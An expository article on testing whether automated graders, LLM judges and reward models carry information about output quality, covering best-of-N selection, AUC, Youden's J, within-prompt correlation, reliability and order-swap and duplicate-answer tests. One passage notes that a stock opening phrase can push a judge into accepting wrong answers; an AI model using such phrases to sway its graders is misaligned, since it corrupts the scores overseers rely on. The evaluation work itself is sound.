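# Detecting noise in automated graders and reward models

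## Automated graders, reward models and best-of-N selection

An automated grader is a procedure that scores the outputs of an AI system without a person judging each one. Developers use these scores to choose which of several answers a user sees, to train models, and to report how well a model performs. The scores serve these purposes only if they are related to the quality of the outputs, and the scores alone do not show whether they are. Statistical tests can show, within limits, whether they carry information about quality or are noise.

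Suppose a team draws 64 answers from a language model for each of 500 prompts. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 100, and the team keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. A single answer scores 50 on average. The average kept score is 80 when the team picks from 4 answers and above 98 when it picks from all 64, so the extra sampling seems to have improved the answers greatly.

A random number generator that draws each score uniformly from 0 to 100 would produce the same averages as the grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest of N random draws is below a value t only if all N draws are, which has probability t^N, so the average highest draw is N/(N+1). Selecting answers by these random scores doesn't improve them. If 30% of the model's answers are correct, about 30% of the kept answers are correct, however many the team samples.

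| Answers sampled per prompt | Average kept score, random scores | Kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 30% |
| 4 | 80.0 | 30% |
| 16 | 94.1 | 30% |
| 64 | 98.5 | 30% |

This also holds when scores are not evenly spread. For random scores from a standard normal distribution, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the classical result that the expected highest of N draws stays below √(2 log N) and approaches it as N grows. At N = 64, that bound is 2.88 standard deviations above the mean, and the actual expected highest score is about 2.34.

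Adding answers to a pool can never lower its highest score, so that score tends to climb as the pool grows, whether the grader is good, random or biased towards wrong answers. How steeply it climbs depends on how widely the scores spread, not on whether they track quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the score of the selected answer keeps rising while its correctness first rises and then falls. The climb is therefore no evidence of quality, and the team has to judge quality by something other than the scores it maximised.

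### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance, and it counts people as graders along with code and models. The three most important kinds of automated grader are rule-based or test-based verifiers, language-model judges and reward models.

A rule-based or test-based verifier is ordinary code. It may compare a final answer with a stored one, or run a program against unit tests (small checks that software does what it should). Verifiers are fast, inexpensive to run and reproducible, but their verdicts can be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place, so a correct script saved in another folder fails.

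A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model given an output and instructions for grading it. The instructions often include a rubric, which lists criteria or score levels and describes each one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using judges with detailed rubrics where no program can check the answer, and validating their verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample. Some judges give each output a number, and others compare two outputs and pick the better one.

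*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge as the whole configuration: the model version, the template around the text, the rubric, the settings for generating the verdict, the code that extracts a score from the reply, and the software that runs the model. Under this definition, changing any of these creates a new judge. This seems right for testing, since a bug in the code that extracts the score can make a competent model's verdicts useless.

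A reward model is a model that someone has trained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe, the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected by a human or by an automatic procedure. If the model gives the two answers scores r₁ and r₂, the recipe takes the probability that the first is the preferred one to be

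e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would change none of the probabilities, so the recipe gives no reason to think that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another.

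Usage varies between authors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) applies the word "verifier" to anything that picks the final answer, including unit tests, language-model judges, reward models and a majority vote, which in effect scores each answer by the number of other samples that agree with it. The kinds of grader also overlap in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that language-model judges now supply training rewards as well as benchmark scores. A statistical test needs only the scores, so it hardly matters how a grader produces them.

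### Best-of-N and the other uses of a score

A candidate is one of several outputs that a model produces for the same prompt. Each candidate has a quality, R, which is what the team wants to know. In mathematics, R may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; for an essay, it may be the average mark from a panel of readers. R is usually expensive to measure, or available only for a small sample, so the team uses a grader, which assigns each candidate a score, S.

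Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates independently from the model for one prompt, computes S for each, and returns the candidate with the highest S, choosing at random among ties. The model does not change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the reward model as a reranker rather than as a training objective.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect grader would pick the first. If a judge gives all four the same mark, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74, the same as sampling once without a judge. The judge's average mark could still be sensible for this prompt, but best-of-N selection needs marks that separate the candidates in the right order.

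Some definitions in the literature assume that a reward model ranks responses correctly. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), for example, defines a reward model as a function that gives higher values to preferable responses to a fixed prompt. This is a reasonable starting point for a paper about how many samples to draw, but for a trained reward model it is an empirical claim that may be false.

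This kind of selection is in regular use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model solved 77.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, in ordinary runs. It reported 82.0% when it used more compute to sample several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the code repository, and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. Unlike the climb in the opening example, this is a gain in tasks solved. But it does not show that the scoring model was informative, because discarding attempts that broke tests could account for some or all of the gain. Comparing the scoring model's choices with random choices among the remaining attempts would show whether it was informative.

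Scores have two other main uses, in training and in reporting. In training, reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely, and developers also use reward models to filter training data. In reporting, a developer or an outside evaluator averages a grader's scores over many prompts and publishes the result as a measure of the model. If scores are random, best-of-64 uses 64 times the computation without improving the output, and a published comparison ranks two models by chance.

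### Statistical terms

Suppose a team takes one correct and one incorrect candidate for each of 100 prompts, and the grader scores the correct one higher for 60 of the prompts.

The null hypothesis is the assumption we test for evidence against, which here is that scores are unrelated to correctness. If it holds, each prompt is a fair coin toss and we expect about 50 wins. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is 0.028, the probability that a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses. It is not the probability that the grader is useless, which would also depend on how common useless graders are.

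A team normally fixes a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and concludes that the grader has a signal if the p-value falls below it. In this experiment, that means 59 wins or more. The false-positive rate is the probability that a grader with no signal passes this test. For the 59-win rule it is 4.4%, so a team that tries twenty useless graders should expect about one to pass.

Power is the probability that the test detects a signal that exists. A grader that truly prefers the correct candidate 60% of the time will reach 59 wins in about 62% of such experiments. For a grader whose true rate is 55%, the power is only about 24%, and raising it to 93% takes 1,000 prompts. A failed test therefore does not show that a grader is noise. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, usefully reports the smallest true effect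 that its design would detect with 80% power. By its formula, which allows for errors in both directions, 100 prompts are enough to detect a departure of about 14 percentage points from chance, but the test can easily miss smaller ones.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For 60 wins in 100, the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%; the method behind it covers the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Unlike a p-value, the interval shows the size of the effect. If the grader won 50.5% of 100,000 comparisons, the p-value would be below 0.001, but the interval would run from about 50.2% to 50.8%. Such a grader does better than chance, but by too little to be useful for most purposes.

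The bootstrap computes such an interval without a formula for the spread. The team draws 100 prompts from its 100 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the win rate. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results. Landesberg resamples whole prompts, keeping all the candidates for each prompt together, because candidates for the same prompt resemble one another.

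A permutation test does something similar for the p-value. The team keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the labels "correct" and "incorrect" within each prompt, and counts the wins again. Shuffling breaks any link between score and quality but preserves everything else about the data. If 283 of 9,999 random shuffles give 60 wins or more, the p-value is (283 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.028, where the added 1 counts the real arrangement. With two candidates per prompt, shuffling amounts to a coin toss for each prompt, so the answer matches the earlier calculation. The method works just as well with 64 candidates and a statistic that has no textbook formula.

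### Three faults that people call noise

People who call a grader noisy may mean that its scores change when it regrades the same output, are unrelated to quality, or depend on some other property of the output. A grader can have any one of these faults without the others, and fixing one may not fix another.

The easiest noise to see is a grader changing its verdict when it grades the same case again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that its most consistent judge on one chat benchmark, the open model Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. Part of the cause is usually temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Lowering it to zero helps, but NAAIMES warns that outputs can still vary, for example because of how a provider batches requests. An unstable grader may still be informative. If each score equals quality plus an independent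 error, averaging four runs halves the typical error, and averaging enough runs gives a close estimate of quality.

Averaging does not help when scores are unrelated to quality. For example, an arbitrary but fixed grader could score each answer by its checksum, a number computed from its characters. Identical text always receives the same score, so the grader passes any consistency test, but it is useless for choosing between answers. Best-of-64 selection with checksums would still show the team in the opening example the same encouraging rise in scores. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with human raters.

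The remaining fault is a bias, and calling it noise tends to mislead. The standard example is a judge that gives higher marks to longer answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) calls this verbosity bias and tests for it by lengthening or shortening an answer while keeping its content the same. Such a judge can be stable and still measure something other than what the team wanted. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, observes that repeating a judgment "sharpens a biased estimate", so repetition makes the scores look more accurate than they are.

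A length-tracking grader's usefulness depends on the candidates it scores. If the longer answers to a prompt also tend to be more complete, its scores carry information about quality, and it will pass a test against quality labels. If the candidates come from a model that pads its answers, the correlation between score and quality may vanish or reverse. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by modelling the score as a function of several properties at once, including the response's length and which model wrote it, so that an analyst can estimate how much of a score difference is associated with each.

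## What it means for a score to carry information about quality

The claim that the score S is uninformative about the quality R among the candidates for a single prompt has three natural definitions. A grader can satisfy a weaker definition while violating a stronger one.

### Three null hypotheses

The strongest is independence: learning a candidate's score does not change the probability of any level of quality. In symbols, for every s and r,

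P(S ≤ s and R ≤ r) = P(S ≤ s) × P(R ≤ r).

The random number generator in the opening example satisfies this on every prompt.

The next hypothesis is only that average quality is the same at every score rank. To define rank, we order all the candidates the model might produce for the prompt by score, breaking ties at random, and give each a rank u from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The quality-by-rank curve, Q(u), is the mean quality of candidates at rank u, and under this hypothesis it is constant. Best-of-N selection then gives average quality for every N, as does any other rule that picks candidates by rank alone.

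The weakest is zero rank correlation, Cov(u, R) = 0, which means that quality has no overall upward or downward trend across the ranks. When answers are simply right or wrong, the usual measure of this trend is the AUC. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the proportion of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half. The two measures are closely linked. A candidate's rank is the share of candidates it outscores, so if a share p of candidates is correct, the mean rank of a correct one is p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × AUC. It follows that

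Cov(u, R) = p(1 − p)(AUC − 0.5),

which is zero exactly when the AUC is 0.5.

Independence implies a flat Q, and a flat Q implies zero rank correlation, but neither converse is true. The first implication holds because if the distribution of quality is the same at every score, so is its mean. The second holds because a constant has zero covariance with any variable.

Q can be flat even when score and quality are not independent. Suppose low-scoring essays all have quality 0.5, while high-scoring ones have quality 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. We can use the score to identify the essays whose quality is uncertain, but choosing by score doesn't improve quality on average. This cannot happen when answers are either right or wrong. The mean quality at each score is then the probability of being correct, which determines the whole distribution, so Q is flat exactly when score and quality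 are independent.

Rank correlation can be zero even when Q is not flat. Suppose 20% of candidates in the bottom third of scores are correct, 50% in the middle third and 20% in the top third. Overall, 30% are correct and the AUC is 0.5. Keeping the higher-scoring of two candidates still gives 30%. But the highest-scoring of 16 candidates almost always comes from the top third, where only 20% are correct. A test based on the AUC cannot detect this pattern, however much data the team collects.

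Kendall's tau, a common statistic, does not fit this chain because it counts how often the higher-scoring candidate of a pair is better or worse and ignores by how much. Suppose low-scoring candidates all have quality 0.5, while high-scoring ones have quality 0.4 five times in six and 1.0 once in six. Both groups average 0.5, so Q is flat, but in a pair with one candidate from each group, the higher-scoring one is worse five times in six. Tau is therefore negative, even though selecting candidates with this grader does not lower average quality.

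### Pass/fail graders and Youden's J

When a grader only passes or fails candidates, and each candidate is either correct or incorrect, a single number, Youden's J, captures any dependence between the grader's verdict and correctness. It is defined as J = a − b, where a is the pass rate of correct candidates and b is the pass rate of incorrect ones, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

If a prompt has both correct and incorrect candidates, J = 0 is equivalent to the verdict being independent of correctness. If J = 0, then a = b, so correct and incorrect candidates have the same chance of passing, and therefore the same chance of failing. Conversely, if the verdict is independent of correctness, both groups have the same pass rate, so a = b and J = 0. The AUC of a pass/fail grader is (1 + J)/2, so all three null hypotheses reduce to J = 0.

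The sign of J determines whether keeping only the passes helps. By Bayes' rule, the share of passing candidates that are correct is

p + p(1 − p) × J / (overall pass rate).

If 30% of candidates are correct, three graders might compare as follows.

| Correct candidates that pass | Incorrect candidates that pass | J | Correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.3 | 39.1% |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 30.0% |
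| 60% | 90% | −0.3 | 22.2% |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires a useful verifier's rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones to sum to less than 1, which is equivalent to J > 0. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a matching result for training, in which the sign of J determines whether a model improves, drifts or gets worse.

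J also measures how much of a real difference between two models appears in a published comparison. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the models' true rates of some behaviour differ by 10 points, the measured difference averages 3 points when the judge has J = 0.3 and zero when it has J = 0.

### Constant, length-loving and misleading graders

A grader that gives every candidate the same score is uninformative under all three definitions, but it can still have high accuracy. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a policy. The first judge has an accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.61, while the second has an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49. A judge that marked every response as compliant would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either, and a J of 0.

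Real judges can come close to this. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plots the scores, from 1 to 10, that four judge models gave to solutions of research-level mathematics problems. The two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while the scores of the Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, clustered near 10. The few scores below 10 from such a grader may still carry some information, but most of its choices between solutions are random.

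The definitions require only that score and quality be statistically dependent, whatever the cause, so a grader that tracks length is informative wherever longer answers are more often correct. Suppose half the candidates are long, and 40% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones are correct. Selecting longer answers then raises the share of correct answers from 30% towards 40%. If padding makes enough wrong answers long that the two percentages swap, selecting longer answers lowers the share from 30% towards 20%.

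After the swap, the grader is misleading because its scores depend on quality in the wrong direction. The scores carry as much statistical information as before, so a test for any dependence will reject the null hypothesis, and a team that treats rejection as approval will deploy a harmful grader. Collot and colleagues note that reversing the verdicts repairs a pass/fail grader with negative J. Reversal does not help the grader whose best candidates rank in the middle third, because its quality-by-rank curve is symmetric.

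In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for such patterns by dividing the mean quality of the top-scoring share of candidates by the mean quality of all candidates for the prompt. A ratio of 1 corresponds to random choice. For the middle-third grader, the ratio is 0.67 for the top third of candidates and 1.17 for the top two-thirds, so picking at random from the top two-thirds would work better than picking the top candidate.

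### Signal between prompts and within a prompt

Some graders' scores reflect only how easy the prompt is. Researchers have deliberately built such graders for machine translation, to check the methods that evaluate translation metrics. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes one that receives the source text but not the translation, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and cannot rank them. It can still predict that a simple passage will be translated well.

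Pooling candidates from different prompts hides this defect. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten score 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten score 0. Pairing each of the 10 correct responses with each of the 10 incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The correct response has the higher score in 81 of them, ties in 18 and loses in 1, so the pooled AUC is 0.9. Within each question every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

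The law of total covariance separates the two kinds of signal. With X for the prompt,

Cov(S, R) = Cov(E[S | X], E[R | X]) + E[Cov(S, R | X)].

The first term is the signal between prompts, or how far prompts with a high average score also have high average quality. The second is the signal within a prompt, averaged over prompts. In the two-question example, the first term is 0.2 and the second is 0, so the pooled correlation of 0.8 comes entirely from the difference between the questions.

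Best-of-N selection compares candidates for the same prompt, so the first term, the signal between prompts, cannot help it. That signal has other uses, such as deciding which prompts to pass to a person. Landesberg argues that pooled agreement can also be the right measure for comparing whole models, though a grader that responds only to the prompt gives two models identical averages if they answer the same prompts.

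Pooling scores across prompts can also hide a real signal. Standard reward model training leaves the overall level of scores for each prompt arbitrary, so a reward model could rank the candidates for every prompt correctly and still show a weak pooled correlation. Averaging within-prompt correlations can hide a signal too. If a grader ranks mathematics answers correctly and essays backwards, its average correlation may be zero even though its scores are informative about both.

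### Landesberg's best-of-4 study

Landesberg measured the difference between the two kinds of signal on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four similar responses: two from the same Llama 70B model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the reference labels was 0.47 across all responses and 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

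The study also reports recovery, which is how much the judge's choices improve quality over random choice, as a percentage of the improvement from perfect choices. Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. The judge is informative but weak, and the weakness is hard to see from the global correlation.

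Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, leaving 26% and 19% within prompts. The within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the global correlation of 0.47. A judge with the same signal between prompts but none within them would still have a global correlation of about 0.41.

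Ties lowered recovery further. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same one in 66.5% of within-prompt comparisons. Landesberg calculates what recovery would be without ties if quality and scores were normally distributed. When both are standardised and their within-prompt correlation is ρ, a candidate with score S has expected quality ρS. The kept candidate's expected quality is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. Perfect selection would obtain the expected highest quality, which equals the expected highest score because both scales have the same distribution. Recovery would then be ρ, or 27% here. Actual recovery was 21.0%, and Landesberg attributes the difference to ties and other departures from these assumptions.

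Landesberg had the judge compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly to see whether it could separate the ones that had tied. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When separate scores had tied but the labels differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. The pairs included 500 with one deliberately bad response, which raises both recovery figures. Direct comparison did not help in a stricter best-of-4 trial, in which the judge compared every pair of candidates. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, it recovered 12.3% of the possible gain, against 26.2% for separate scores.

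#### What the reference labels are

The labels in the main study are stored scores from an earlier data release. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) appears to describe the same data, with a matching set of models and about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its labels are quality scores from OpenAI's GPT-5, one per response, generated at temperature 1. No person rated the responses. The 21.0% is thus a share of the improvement that GPT-5's scores would allow, and a judge that scored responses as GPT-5 does would do well whether or not people agreed with those scores.

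Randomness in the labels, by contrast, makes the judge look worse than it is. Each label comes from a single run, and its random error mostly affects the differences within a prompt. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were random error, the judge's correlation with the stable part would be about 0.38 instead of 0.27. Measured recovery would also be too low, because "perfect" selection by noisy labels partly picks responses whose labels are high by chance.

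It is also unclear which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5 at temperature 0. Landesberg and Narayan name the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano, and they report that GPT-5 did not offer temperature 0 when they ran their experiment. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reports that the judge scores in the public sample of the data are also attributed to GPT-4.1-nano. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the direct comparisons from GPT-5, some of the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% would come from using a stronger judge that also supplied the labels.

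Sood's reanalysis confirms the problem with ties. The judge gave a score of exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of the 480 labelled responses in the public sample, and 23 of 49 same-prompt comparisons were ties. The judge got 22 of the other 26 right, but 18 of those 26 involved a deliberately unhelpful response. It got four of the remaining eight right.

Landesberg's other experiments show that the difference between global and within-prompt correlation does not depend on these labels.

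| Candidates | Reference labels | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar responses, 5,000 prompts | Stored model scores | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |
| Mathematics answers, 512 prompts | Correct or incorrect | 0.38 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Four draws from one model, 24 prompts | GPT-5.2 scores | 0.70 | 0.29 | 2.2% |

The mathematics result is the most reassuring because its labels are objective. The last row is closest to how developers use best-of-N, since all candidates come from one model, but 24 prompts are too few to treat 2.2% as a precise estimate. Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the main prompts, and each had a higher correlation globally than within prompts. The strongest, GPT-5.2, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain, so not all language-model judges select weakly.

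### Informative for which prompts, candidates and quality?

Whether a grader is informative can depend on the distribution of prompts, the generator (the model that produces the candidates) and the notion of quality, so a claim that it is informative is incomplete without all three. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each set of four, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the four similar responses.

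*Variation in Verification* (2025) finds similar effects in language models that check answers. These models recognised correct answers more often on easier problems. When a stronger model produced the answers, they caught far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. J therefore tends to fall as the generator improves, so a grader that passed a test on answers from last year's model may fail when grading its successor. Cai and colleagues assume constant error rates in their basic model, but acknowledge that real errors can depend on an answer's content. For example, a stock opening phrase can make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer.

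Whether a score carries information also depends on which kind of quality it is meant to measure. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) inserts a single error into the record of an AI research agent's work, then checks whether a judge scores the original higher than the damaged copy. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 81.8% of structural errors in tool use, but for only 15.0% of analysis errors in the agent's reasoning. The benchmark counts equal scores as failures, so the 15.0% figure does not show that the judge preferred the damaged copies. A grader that gave every record the same score would have an AUC of 0.5 but would score 0% on this benchmark.

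## Tests that need no quality labels: repeats, duplicates and damaged inputs

A team can check some of a grader's behaviour without quality labels, which are expensive. It can score the same candidate several times, show a judge two copies of one answer, or damage an answer and see whether its score falls.

### Repeated scoring and reliability

Suppose a grader scores each of 64 candidates for one prompt five times. The scores vary because the candidates differ and because the grader may score the same candidate differently on different calls. If T is a candidate's average score over unlimited calls, the law of total variance splits the variance of a single score S:

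Var(S) = Var(T) + E[Var(S | candidate)].

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same split for models that answer each question many times. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from differences between candidates, Var(T)/Var(S). It is an intraclass correlation, which measures how alike observations in the same group are. Here, each group is the set of scores for one candidate. If the calls are independent, reliability equals the correlation between two scores of the same candidate.

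Suppose a grader scores each candidate five times. The variance among a candidate's five scores averages 64 across candidates, and the variance of the candidates' mean scores is 48.8. Call noise contributes 64/5 = 12.8 to the variance of the means, so Var(T) is 48.8 − 12.8 = 36. The reliability of a single call is therefore 36/(36 + 64) = 0.36. Without the subtraction, it would come out as 0.43.

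Reliability limits how closely scores can follow quality. Write S = T + e, where e is the error of one call. This error averages zero for every candidate, so it is uncorrelated with quality R, and Cov(S, R) = Cov(T, R). Dividing by the standard deviations of S and R gives

Corr(S, R) = Corr(T, R) × √reliability.

No correlation exceeds 1, so the correlation between score and quality cannot exceed the square root of reliability, which is 0.6 here. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the same rule for psychological measurement, where a reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at 0.63. Averaging several calls raises the cap because it shrinks the call variance.

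| Calls averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with quality | Correlation if T correlates 0.5 with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The cap can rule out a grader without any quality labels. When scores and quality are normally distributed, best-of-N selection recovers a share of the possible gain equal to the within-prompt correlation between them. A team that needs 70% of that gain can therefore reject this grader if it is called once per candidate, but the cap doesn't rule it out with four calls per candidate.

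High reliability, however, is not evidence that a grader's scores carry information about quality. The checksum grader's arbitrary but fixed scores carry none, yet its reliability is 1, and so its cap is also 1. Setting a judge's temperature to zero can also push its reliability towards 1, by making it repeat the same verdict whether or not that verdict is right.

Random error in the labels lowers the maximum correlation a team can measure between the grader's scores and the labels. *A standard for test reliability in group research* presents Spearman's attenuation formula, which sets this maximum at the square root of the product of the grader's and the labels' reliabilities. If the labels had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation for the grader in the example could not exceed 0.42 with a single call.

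#### Reliability depends on the candidates

If the candidates differed more, so that Var(T) was 144 instead of 36, the grader's reliability would be 0.69 with the same call noise. Pooling prompts also raises reliability. In Landesberg's main study, 74% of the variance in judge scores lay between prompts. If that held here, the pooled reliability would be 0.83, but the reliability within a prompt would still be 0.36. For best-of-N, a team should measure reliability within prompts and on its own generator's candidates.

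*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20 can fail to reflect a judge's errors. KR-20 measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank a set of answers, and it needs only one run and no labels. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists, its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522, while error-free verdicts on the same answers had a KR-20 of 0.523. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

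*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and treats low reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the samples vary. This seems right, because a decent judge could fall below 0.7 on a set of very similar answers.

#### How often verdicts change

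Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the task. The median rate across tasks was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. Setting the temperature to zero made these differences less frequent but did not eliminate them.

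The answers were close in quality, which makes changes in the verdict more likely, but candidates for the same prompt are often close too. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some changes may reflect position rather than randomness in the calls. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

### Order swaps

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. To test for this, a team presents every pair in both orders. A judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times, so it picks the answer shown first in half of the comparisons.

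Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judges with MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts have compared. They define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by one position. The open model Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of any judge, 0.192, although its agreement with itself on repeated runs was 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias of 0.125 and self-agreement of 0.988.

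Let f be the share of pairs in which the first position wins in both orders, and s the share in which the second does. Without ties, the first position wins 0.5 + (f − s)/2 of all comparisons. A bias of 0.192 means that f and s differ by 0.384, so position decided the verdict for at least 38% of pairs. This figure is approximate because ties probably affect the published numbers. For example, Llama 3.3 70B has a position bias of 0.057, which without ties would mean that at least 11.4% of its verdicts changed when the pairs were swapped. Only 7.7% did, so there must have been ties if both figures come from the same pairs.

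A position bias of zero shows only that f and s are equal. Both could be 0.2, so a team should also report how often a swap changes the verdict.

A judge that fails an order-swap test can't be used with a single order. Running both orders and treating a split verdict as a tie removes the bias and keeps whatever information the judge has, but doubles the number of judge calls. Usami and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist requirements, and it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs. When one answer met five more requirements than the other, the model picked the better answer every time.

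### Exact duplicates

In an exact-duplicate test, a judge compares two copies of the same answer, so the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues call any other valid verdict "dark current", after the current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

Their main study used 102 previously unused rows from the benchmark RewardBench 2, 17 from each of its six subsets. Each row has a prompt, an answer that the benchmark marks as chosen, and rejected answers. They paired the chosen answer with an exact copy of itself, and also with a rejected answer of similar length. The second pairing uses the benchmark's labels to show what the duplicates miss. Ties and wrong choices both counted as failures, and a judge passed if the 95% lower bound on its success rate was at least .75. The judges were two Qwen models, each tested with a neutral rubric and a strict one.

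| Judge and rubric | Preferences between duplicates | Chosen answer picked | Lower bound | Picked if ties are split at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0/102 | 82.4% | .779 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0/102 | 58.8% | .539 | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0/102 | 87.3% | .833 | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0/102 | 79.4% | .745 | 83% |

No combination produced a preference between duplicates. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.9%, because a judge with that rate would produce no preferences in 102 trials about one time in twenty. The lower bounds for both strict rubrics, .539 and .745, were still below the .75 threshold.

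A miss does not mean that these judges choose at random. With the strict rubric, Qwen2.5-32B tied in 67 of its 204 comparisons and chose wrongly in only 16. If the ties were split at random, it would pick the chosen answer about 75% of the time, well above chance.

Usami and colleagues found the opposite combination when they repeated the test with gpt-oss-120b and the neutral rubric. The model preferred one of two identical answers in 2 of 102 cases. The upper bound on that rate was 6.0%, above their 5% limit, but the model picked the chosen answer 89% of the time.

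When the test was extended to 485 more rows with a single Qwen3.5-35B judge, it again found no preferences between duplicates. The judge passed the overall threshold with both rubrics. But on prompts that test precise instruction following, it preferred the chosen answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons (37.7%) under the strict rubric. Ties count as failures, so the judge did not necessarily prefer the worse answers, but the result shows that a judge can pass overall and still do poorly on a subset.

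Any grader that always gives identical text the same score will tie on duplicates, so the checksum grader passes this test. A judge that calls every comparison a tie also passes.

#### Blank inputs

In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, acting as the judge, called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers. But it picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs of answers made only of spaces. Pooling the three groups gives a rate of 80/120, or 67%, which would wrongly suggest that the judge usually picks a winner between identical ordinary answers.

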